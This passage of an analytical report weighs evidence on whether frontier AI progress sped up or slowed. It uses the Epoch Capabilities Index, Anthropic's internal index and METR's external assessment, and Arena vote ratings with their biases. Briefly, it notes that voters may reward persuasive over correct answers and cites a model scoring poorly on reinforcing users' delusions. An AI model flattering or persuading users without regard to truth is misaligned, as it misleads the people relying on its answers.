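| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |

The acceleration appears in every row and is smallest in the longest series, which starts in 2021. Epoch AI chose that series, although it is the least favourable to its conclusion.

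But the long series has a problem too, because its figure of 8.3 averages two very different periods. From Gopher, a DeepMind model, to GPT-4, the frontier rose by almost 22 points in fifteen months, or about 17 points a year. Then it hardly moved for a year. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that growth in 2024 returned to its 2022 pace after a lull, rather than reaching a new high.

The early scores are too uncertain to settle this. Epoch AI's interval for Gopher runs from 82.3 to 109.5, and its interval for Megatron-Turing NLG, which held the record in early 2022, runs from 93.9 to 127.2. A score at the top of the second range would match GPT-4 Turbo's. Epoch AI advises caution with any ECI estimate from before 2023.

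Starting with GPT-4 avoids those models, but the result then depends heavily on GPT-4's score, whose interval in the same data runs from 114.6 to 132.7. The low end is below GPT-3.5's estimated score of 118.6, and the high end is above the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out fifteen months after GPT-4. If GPT-4's true score were 114.6 and all the other scores stayed the same, the earlier rate in the last row of the table would be about 13 points a year instead of 2.7, and most of the acceleration would disappear. If it were 132.7, the line before April 2024 would slope downwards.

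More data have since narrowed that range. In the September 2026 edition, the low end of GPT-4's interval is 120.8. Even if GPT-4's true score were that low, the climb to GPT-4 Turbo's estimated score would be only 6.4 points a year, less than half the later pace. A slow year after GPT-4 therefore looks likely, although GPT-4 Turbo's score is also uncertain.

### How past scores move

Refitting the ECI with new results adds uncertainty that the published intervals don't fully show. Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points between updates.

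The two anchors can also shift other models' scores. If new results raised GPT-5's raw score from 2.65 to 2.75 and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition, but each raw unit would be worth about 21 ECI points instead of 24. A model with a raw score of 2.80 would fall from 153.6 to 151.1, and GPT-4, at 1.60, would rise from 125.0 to 125.5.

Most record-setters' scores changed by about a point or less between the breakpoint data and the September 2026 edition. Gemini 3 Pro went from 154.0 to 153.1, for instance, and o1 from 142.3 to 142.7. Some models with fewer results changed more, such as Llama 3-70B, which rose from 119.1 to 122.6. The November 2026 edition changed the early growth rate more, because it lowered GPT-4's score to 122. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed at 130, so the rate between the two models rose from 3.0 to 6.3 points a year.

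One change appears to correct the score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the breakpoint data lists as a record 132.3 in May 2024, just after the supposed break. The September 2026 edition lists two versions of the model, with scores of 127.2 for May and 132.7 for September, so the earlier dataset had apparently combined the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the false record in the series. With the break still held at 8 April, the slopes before and after it become 8.0 and 15.9, so the mistake did not create the acceleration.

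### A single jump or a faster pace

A sceptic could argue that scores rose quickly in 2024 because reasoning models lifted the frontier once, and that growth then returned to its old rate. Joined lines are poorly suited to testing this because they have to meet, so they can't show a jump.

Epoch AI avoids the problem in its September 2026 analysis by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. It counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as reasoning, along with seven earlier models it names, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and counts the rest as non-reasoning. The line through the 10 record-setting non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year, and the line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models rises by 14.

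The frontier jumped in September 2024, but a single jump can't explain the record. When o1-mini came out on 12 September, the reasoning line stood at 137.3, which was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line at 132.6. If growth had then returned to its old rate, the frontier would have reached only about 148 by June 2026, when the reasoning line stands at 162. That is 18 points above where the non-reasoning line would have been. The jump accounts for fewer than 5 of those points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

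The jump helps explain why the joined lines bend in April 2024, five months before o1-mini. The two separate lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024. Lines that have to meet can only approximate a jump by starting the steep part too early. The April date is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up began before reasoning models.

The non-reasoning models are stronger evidence for an early start. Nine of the ten record-setters came out between February 2024 and February 2025, and a line through those nine rises by about 11 points a year, not far below the 14 of the reasoning models. The rate for all ten is only 6 because the first, GPT-4, was almost as good as the best non-reasoning model a year later.

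This makes Epoch AI's contrast between 6 and 14 look too sharp. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split stands for several changes that happened within a few months of each other. Companies let models use more computing power for each answer, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Some of that training may also have improved models that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning, so the company labels may hide what the two groups had in common. The data support a speed-up during 2024 more strongly than the claim that reasoning models caused all of it.

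### Gains from a low base

The faster pace might also be temporary. The computing power used for a new training method can grow very quickly while it is a small share of the total, but growth has to slow once that share is large. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument when o3 was new. Computing power for reasoning training was then growing tenfold every few months. At that rate, it would match the total used for the largest training runs in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

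The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that the reasoning phase of training started from a low base, typically between 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶. That left room for two or three tenfold increases, which would be used up in 6 to 15 months if each took three to five months.

Ho and colleagues found that ability rises by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. If the same is true of reasoning training, progress should slow sharply when its compute goes from growing tenfold every four months to growing fourfold a year. The first rate gives three tenfold increases a year and the second gives 0.6, so the yearly gain would fall by about four-fifths if reasoning training were the only source of progress.

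The ECI showed no such slowdown up to June 2026. From o1-mini on, the frontier rose by almost 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. Either reasoning training had more room to grow than the argument assumed, or other improvements made up for its slowdown. The ECI doesn't show which explanation is right, because it contains no information about how companies trained their models.

Using more computing power when answering could have a similar temporary effect. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, raises the possibility that this may be speeding up growth in METR's measure for a while. Epoch AI's two lines can't test this either, since they don't hold the cost of an answer constant. A straight line through 21 months of records shows that the gains had not yet run out, but it doesn't show how much longer their sources will last.

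Epoch AI extended its reasoning line beyond June 2026, with a 90% range for the next record. On 1 September, the frontier was 162.5, below the line's 165.2 but just inside the range. By mid-November, the line reaches 168 and the range runs from about 164 to 174. The November edition's best score, 173, is near the top of that range, so it could reflect either a further speed-up in 2026 or an unusually strong model on the same trend.

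## The case that growth sped up again in 2026

The public ECI rose at a steady pace from the first reasoning models until September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, computes its own version of the index, and its models' scores on that version have risen much faster since October 2025. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

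A steeper index doesn't by itself mean that Anthropic's researchers get more done, and if they do, AI may not be the reason.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's version of the ECI, which METR calls AECI, uses item response theory, like the original. According to hugobowne's summary in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic combines them with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

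Like Epoch AI, Anthropic looks for an acceleration by comparing the slopes of two joined lines. Only models that beat all of the company's previous models directly affect the ratio of the two slopes.

A developer's own index can bend upwards even when the industry's frontier does not, if the developer falls behind and then catches up. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led the field at the end of February 2024, and its Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026, so Anthropic's best score and the industry's best score rose by the same 36 points between those dates. But in late September 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3 points behind GPT-5. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year before then and 22.4 points a year afterwards, or 1.7 times as fast. The industry's best score rose by 14.8 points a year and then 18.0 over the same periods,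 or 1.2 times as fast.

Anthropic reports AECI results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts the trend through Claude Opus 4.6 at about 13.6 points a year. The first clear departure from that trend was Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, which is 5.8 points above the line. Opus 4.7, which came out slightly later, is only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error, so the case for a new trend depended on one model at that stage.

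By the autumn, Anthropic was reporting a broader speed-up. Thezvi's Substack post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites figures of at least 1.5 times from the September 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card.

### METR's estimate of the slope

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. They analysed Anthropic's benchmark scores and its records on training, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, but did not test the unreleased models themselves.

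In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, according to Globaia. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. For a model Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access to it.

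According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unreleased models made a lasting change in the growth rate look more plausible than a one-time jump. With only the public models, as thezvi points out, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that growth otherwise kept its old rate.

The 95% interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

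When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR considers two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may have lagged behind the frontier in 2025, in which case its record understates how fast the field was moving then, and 1.4 is the better estimate. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

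The public scores offer some support for the first explanation, since they show Anthropic behind in September 2025. But they don't rule out the second, because tuning by other companies would also have made Anthropic look behind.

### How far METR trusts the result

Drawing on more than AECI, METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Most of the team agreed with this judgment. It applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, and METR is less sure about broader work.

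METR lists reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speedup, and AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in the most recent data and AECI has at times understated the growth in the models' real-world impact.

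The best models are also close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. METR has a similar problem with its own tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Outsiders can't properly weigh these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

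METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His agreement doesn't independently confirm the findings, because METR worked from Anthropic's own scores.

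### Whether the laboratory works faster

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much this raised a researcher's total output. The increase is less than eightfold because research doesn't need code in a fixed proportion, and people write more code when it takes less effort, including code they would once have done without. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output.

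This result assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, which may not be true if AI systems write longer programs for the same job. Kwa presents the result as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

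METR gave these polls little weight. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey about AI's ability to automate research, which the report partly relied on. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

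Even an accurate figure for personal productivity would not show how fast models improve. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power, and many quick experiments may produce nothing useful. One employee told METR that AI let people try ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. That is good evidence of faster work, but those ideas were probably less promising on average than the ones people were already trying.

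### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Causes other than AI could also have contributed, such as hiring, which one employee named as probably the biggest factor. When Mythos Preview came out, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human work. METR likewise thinks non-AI causes played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this share very uncertain.

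In September 2026, the Claude Opus 5.5 card found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's central estimate, published later, does not contradict this. According to Globaia, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that if the total acceleration is twofold and AI's share is 80%, AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times. This matches 2 to the power of 0.8, which treats AI and the other causes as factors that multiply. By the same rule, the total acceleration would have to reach about 2.4 times before AI's part was twofold, which is above METR's central estimate but well within the range METR considers plausible.

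Other documents suggest that Anthropic's public position was too cautious. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, Brinsa reports. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

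METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in a comment that thezvi quotes. As she reads Anthropic's safety policy, the company has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

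Anthropic has not conceded a twofold effect of AI in any of these documents. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis, including its position on the policy's thresholds, in the coming weeks. For now, the September finding is in doubt but has not been overturned.

### Why the public index looks steady

In September 2026, Epoch AI still described the public frontier as growing linearly, at 14 points a year. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, also argue that 2026's models are close to trend.

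The disagreement with Anthropic's figures starts with Mythos Preview. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model represents about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index. A chart by Naam shows it on trend. According to a comment on Todd's Substack, the chart uses the same AECI scores but converts them to the public scale so that Mythos Preview can be compared with models from OpenAI and Google.

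The same model can be a large jump for Anthropic and only slightly above trend for the industry. On the public ECI, a line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 reaches 155.4 in early April 2026, while Epoch AI's line through the whole industry's reasoning models is at 159.6 on the same date. If a point means roughly the same on both scales, a model 5.8 points above Anthropic's line would score about 161.

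The next table makes the same comparison for the whole period. The first two rows come from fitting joined lines, with the bend fixed at 1 October 2025, to the record-setting models in Epoch AI's September data from Claude 3 Opus onward. The last two rows are METR's estimates.

| Index and models | Points per year before October 2025 | Points per year since | Acceleration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
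| Public ECI, all developers | 16.1 | 14.8 | 0.9 |
| Public ECI, Anthropic only | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 |
| AECI, all developers | – | – | 1.4 |
| AECI, Anthropic only | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |

Looking only at Anthropic's models raises the ratio by about half on the public index and by about a third on AECI. The choice of models therefore explains much of the disagreement. However, the 1.4 in the second row falls to 1.2 without Claude Fable 5, the last of the five Anthropic models after the bend.

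The period covered also affects the result. Epoch AI's September data end before the autumn's releases, whereas METR's include models that Anthropic finished training in September and October. On the public index, the frontier rose by 15.6 points a year from the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to October 2025. It then rose by 13.6 points a year up to 1 September 2026, or 0.9 times the earlier rate. If the later period is extended to mid-November, using Globaia's figure of 174 for the November record, its rate is 21.4 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier rate. Eleven weeks of new releases and a refit of the scores turned a slight slowdown into a speed-up. Since the new end date falls just after a record, the 1.4 may be too high.

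Differences in the tests could also contribute to the disagreement. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and long computer-based tasks, while Epoch AI's relies more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Checking this would require Anthropic's internal results. However, when both indices include all developers and the autumn of 2026, they give about the same ratio, 1.4, so there is little difference left for the tests to account for. The match may be a coincidence, because the two calculations use different models and dates.

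## The case that the frontier is slowing

The best evidence for a slowdown comes from Arena's text ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model of November 2026, leads February's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, by 24 points, so it would win only about 53% of the votes between them.

The top Arena rating has risen about 30 points a year since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, more slowly than before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives the top rating as 1,322 in May 2023 (GPT-4), 1,405 in February 2025 (o1), and 1,503 in March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). The rating therefore rose about 47 points a year between the first two dates and about 90 points a year between the last two.

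Growth in 2026 looks slow, but how slow depends on the comparison. Its pace is about two-thirds of the pace before February 2025, and only a third of the 90 points a year after that. The 90-point rate is probably too high to count as normal, because that period begins just before some strong releases, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took first place in March 2025.

The gain in 2026 also came late. In an Arena ranking that seems to date from September, judging by the models it lists, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,506 points and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505. The best rating had risen by one point in seven months. Arena then added Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Gemini 4 Carbon followed. Between September and November, the best rating rose at a rate of more than 100 points a year, though two months is too short to give a meaningful rate. This looks like a long plateau followed by a jump,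 and it's too early to tell whether the jump ended the slowdown.

The ratings suggest a slowdown, though commentators have read them differently. In the November ranking, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting is 108th, twelve places below the older GPT-4.5, and Claude Fable 5 hardly raised the top rating. These results don't support the "step change" that Tunguz (2026), an investor writing in July, saw beginning with these two models.

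The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring?*, which uses an earlier name of the site, argues that ratings rose unexpectedly fast in 2025. It uses a straight-line formula from an older forecasting paper, with a slope of 159 points a year, which predicts 1,406 for GPT-5. GPT-5's rating was 1,442 at the time of the post. Extended to November 2026, the line reaches 1,612, 85 points above Gemini 4 Carbon. The line is a poor guide to the frontier, so this gap is weak evidence of a dramatic slowdown. For March 2023 it gives about 1,024, almost 300 points below GPT-4's rating in Stanford HAI's history, so it greatly overstates past growth.

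### Convergence between companies

Stanford HAI concludes that the leading companies are converging. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481) were within 25 points of each other. In the previous year's report, the top four spanned about 97 points. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win 76% of head-to-head votes.

Companies can converge without the frontier slowing, because a slowdown depends on how far the best score moves between two dates, not on the distance between companies on one date. If the leader gains 100 points in a year and its rivals gain 150, the companies converge while the frontier keeps rising.

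Between the two Stanford reports, the gap between the top four companies shrank from about 97 points to 22, while the best rating rose faster than before. Since March 2026, the gap has widened, in a year when the frontier has risen slowly. In the November ranking, Google has 1,527 points, Meta 1,512 and Anthropic 1,507. No other company is in the top fifteen, so the fourth company has at most 1,493 points. It has at least 1,481, the score of a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The top four therefore span at least 34 points.

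### Answers that voters can't tell apart

The main objection to the case for a slowdown is that chat votes may no longer detect progress. Many visitors ask for things that good models could already do years ago, such as writing a polite email or a summary. If both answers are good enough, the more capable model wins no extra votes.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that voters notice no difference on a share s of all prompts. On those prompts they vote for a tie or guess, and either way each model gets half the credit. On the remaining prompts, the better model wins with its true probability p. Its overall win rate is then

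observed win rate = s/2 + (1 − s)p

A true lead of 200 points corresponds to p = 76%. If s is 0.3, the observed win rate is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.76, or about 68%, which Arena would convert into a lead of 132 points. If s is 0.7, the observed win rate is about 58% and Arena's lead is 55 points. The last column of the table shows the largest lead a model could get by winning every prompt on which voters see a difference.

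| Share of prompts with no visible difference | Observed win rate | Measured lead | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 200 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 68% | 132 | 301 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 92 | 191 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 55 | 108 |

Suppose the best model truly improves by 200 points every year, and s is 0.3 in the first year and 0.7 in the second. The measured gain falls from 132 points to 55, an acceleration ratio of 0.4, even though the true rate of improvement has not changed.

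The example shows only that the effect could be large enough. For small gaps, the measured lead is roughly (1 − s) times the true lead, where s is the share of prompts with no visible difference. In the November ranking, growth fell from at least 68 points a year before February 2026 to about 30 afterwards. If s was 0.3 in the earlier period, the true pace was about 97 points a year, and s would have to have more than doubled, to about 0.7, for that pace to look like 30.

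The timing also fits this explanation poorly. If s had been rising slowly for years, measured growth should have weakened gradually, but in Stanford HAI's history it was fastest after February 2025. The explanation can still work if true progress sped up enough in 2025 to hide the loss, or if models did not pass the level that most voters can judge until around the start of 2026.

The frequency of ties could help test this objection. On Arena, people can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both bad". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 that include these votes. If ordinary ties between top models have become much more common since then, the objection is stronger. More "both bad" votes would instead show that people were asking for things neither model could do.

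The mix of prompts has probably also changed in a way that makes differences between models easier to see. LMArena reported substantial increases in hard prompts, to 37% of recent prompts, and in coding prompts, to 26%. Part of the increase in hard prompts may not be real, because LMArena had also replaced the AI model that sorts prompts into categories. Based on LMArena's published error rates for the old and new sorting models, the new one would label about 20% more prompts as hard even if people asked the same questions.

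### Coding and expert prompts

If easy prompts are hiding progress, difficult prompts should separate the models more clearly. In November 2025, Arena introduced a category of difficult prompts called Arena Expert. It includes only the 5.5% of prompts that need the deepest and most specific reasoning, while Arena's older hard category includes about a third. Arena says expert prompts produce "sharper separations between models".

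The ratings of two models that appear in both the coding and overall rankings support this. In the coding ranking of 14 May 2026, Arena (2026) rated the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,563 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1,517, a gap of 46 points. In the overall ranking of November, the gap is 35 points. The coding gap is about 30% larger, as one would expect if, for example, voters saw a difference on 65% of coding prompts and 50% of all prompts. But this is only one pair, and the two rankings are six months apart.

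Technical prompts don't separate the top models any better than Arena's overall ranking does. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's software and IT services category with 1,549 points, one point ahead of the runner-up. Its overall lead is seven points.

These figures don't show whether coding ratings have flattened. The best coding score in May, 1,563, can't be compared with the best software score in November, 1,549, to show that models got worse, because the coding category selects prompts by their content and the software category selects them by occupation, so they contain different contests. A fair test would compare the best coding models of February and November within one ranking, and do the same for hard and expert prompts. Until someone does this, the flattening is established only for the overall ratings.

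Some models differ much more on longer tasks. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) scores AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, on real coding work. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 5 points in the text ranking. The two scales differ, so the 107-point lead can't be read as a win rate from chat votes, but a model can evidently improve a lot at long coding tasks without becoming more popular in chat. Arena launched its agent rankings in June 2026, too recently to show whether progress there is speeding up or slowing down.

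### The anchor and the published history

Arena fixes its scale by holding one old model at a set rating. In 2025 this was Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. The choice of anchor doesn't affect the gaps within a single ranking, so it can't distort the 24-point gain since February.

Comparisons between rankings from different dates are less reliable. If people start asking harder questions and Mixtral loses more often, its rating stays fixed, so the ratings of newer models rise instead and growth looks faster than it was. If the questions get easier for Mixtral, growth looks slower than it was.

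Such shifts are large enough to change the measured gains. GPT-4 has 1,322 points in Stanford HAI's published history but at most 1,305 in the November 2026 ranking. The frontier has therefore risen by 205 points since GPT-4 using the older score, or by at least 222 using the newer one. Stanford HAI also reports about 1,510 points for the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, compared with 1,503 in November. Starting from the earlier score would cut this year's gain from 24 points to about 17. The rates of 47 and 90 points a year come from the published history, so they are less reliable than the rate for 2026.

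### Style and persuasion

People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, even when the content is no better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes how Arena tries to remove this effect. It adds style to the rating model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄

The four z's stand for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ's show how much each one affects votes. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so a gap of 20 tokens (pieces of words) counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

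Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others. If LMSYS scaled the differences by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 Arena points, more than the frontier's whole gain since February. With the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

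The correction lowers measured growth if new models write longer answers than old ones, and raises it if they write shorter ones. It can also remove real progress. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step explanations, which make answers both longer and better. A change in voters' taste could also affect measured growth, but LMArena found that the style coefficients were fairly stable in the data it examined. Joining old ratings without the correction to newer ones with it is a bigger problem. Tunguz, for instance, reported that the top rating rose from 1,287 to 1,339 in four months of 2024, or about 156 points a year. Comparing this with the 30 points a year in the current ranking would mean comparing a short burst of growth with a longer period, possibly under different rules.

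Persuasion is harder to correct for than length. *What is LMArena actually measuring?* suggests that voters may reward convincing answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Its main example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 71 points above the post's trend line but did badly on a test of whether models reinforce users' delusions. If models became more persuasive mostly in 2025, part of that year's measured growth was not growth in capability, and the slowdown in 2026 is smaller than it looks. But the evidence consists of a few models and a trend line that fits the frontier poorly, and the post also offers several other explanations.

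### Votes from direct chats and follow-ups

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, which should, if anything, raise measured growth. According to Arena, these chats contain more hard prompts, coding and long queries than its usual contests. They also produce no ties, because Arena discards the contest if the user skips the vote. If people skipped every contest in which they saw no difference, the 200-point lead in the worked example would show up in full. The actual effect would be smaller, because some people would guess instead and these chats supply only some of the votes. Even so, the slowdown is harder to blame on the new votes.

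In September 2025, Arena had already begun to remove votes from people whose voting pattern looked arbitrary. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, as do prompts where the models' answers don't visibly differ, so removing them also widens the gaps between models. Other changes don't clearly widen or narrow the gaps. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to pairings that occur very often, which widens the margins of error. A new data pipeline in January 2026 changed the rankings only slightly.

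Follow-up questions may have lowered this year's measured growth a little. Since 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both see the previous winner's answer. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's data came from these follow-ups. Including them lowered the ratings of all Gemini models and raised the rating of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 2026 comparison, the old leader is a Claude model and the new one is a Gemini model. If the 2025 pattern still holds for these newer models, the true gap between them is somewhat larger than 24 points.

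### Private testing

Companies can raise their ratings by privately testing several versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied data on about two million contests and found that a few large companies did this much more than others. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this.

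Even if all the versions are equally good, one will get lucky with its votes, so the best score is too high on average. The paper gives two sizes for this effect in simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These can't both describe the same simulation, since more versions should produce a larger boost.

Arena replied that the result depended on how much the simulated scores varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says the boost disappears as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports Arena's smaller figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the typical random error is about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

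Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site, in which two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097. Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them may be noise. The margins of the two different versions overlap slightly too, but voters may also prefer one version to the other, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage.

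The version of a model that Arena's voters like best may not be the most capable in general, though Arena approves of companies using the site to find their best version. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

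These advantages distort measured growth only if they change over time. If every leading model got the same boost, it would cancel out when one rating is subtracted from another. If companies tested and tuned more heavily in 2025 than before, growth that year looked too fast, which would exaggerate the slowdown afterwards. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older than their records, which begin in January 2025. They point to November 2024, when OpenAI took first place from Google and lost it again a day later, too quickly for either company to have built a new model.

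Luck in private tests has the opposite effect on the current ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has been collecting votes since February, so any boost from a lucky start has worn off, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon is new and may still have some of its boost. Arena estimates the boost at 11 points, which would be almost half of the 24-point gain. To limit the problem, Arena has since September 2025 marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they receive enough votes after release. If some of the boost remains, the frontier has risen even more slowly in 2026 than the ratings indicate.

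## Why a commercial average gives no long-run rate without restitching

Arena has changed its procedure in small steps and still uses a single fit for all the models in its ranking. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index lacks this continuity because the company keeps replacing the index's tests.

The index replaces its tests because it is meant to be a "composite measure of model capabilities across tasks reflecting real-world usage today", as Artificial Analysis (2026) described it when announcing version 5 in October. People choosing a model this month want tests that resemble their work and still separate the leading models. A test that every good model passes doesn't help them choose, even if it is the only one that allows a comparison with the models of two years ago.

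Artificial Analysis used to treat its index as a record of progress as well. Its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) charted the scores over time, and in June 2026 the company still described the index as a metric for "tracking AI progress". With version 5, it began using a separate index to track progress.

### The versions from 2024 to 2026

Versions 1.0 to 1.3 lasted from January 2024 to 10 February 2025. Version 2.0 followed with seven tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (advanced science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), LiveCodeBench and SciCode (programming), and AIME and MATH-500 (mathematics). The table lists the main changes since then, based on Artificial Analysis's announcements and the version history it publishes with its methodology.

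| Version | Start | Removed | Added | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | IFBench (following instructions), AIME 2025 | revised |
| 2.2 | 6 Aug 2025 | – | AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | revised |
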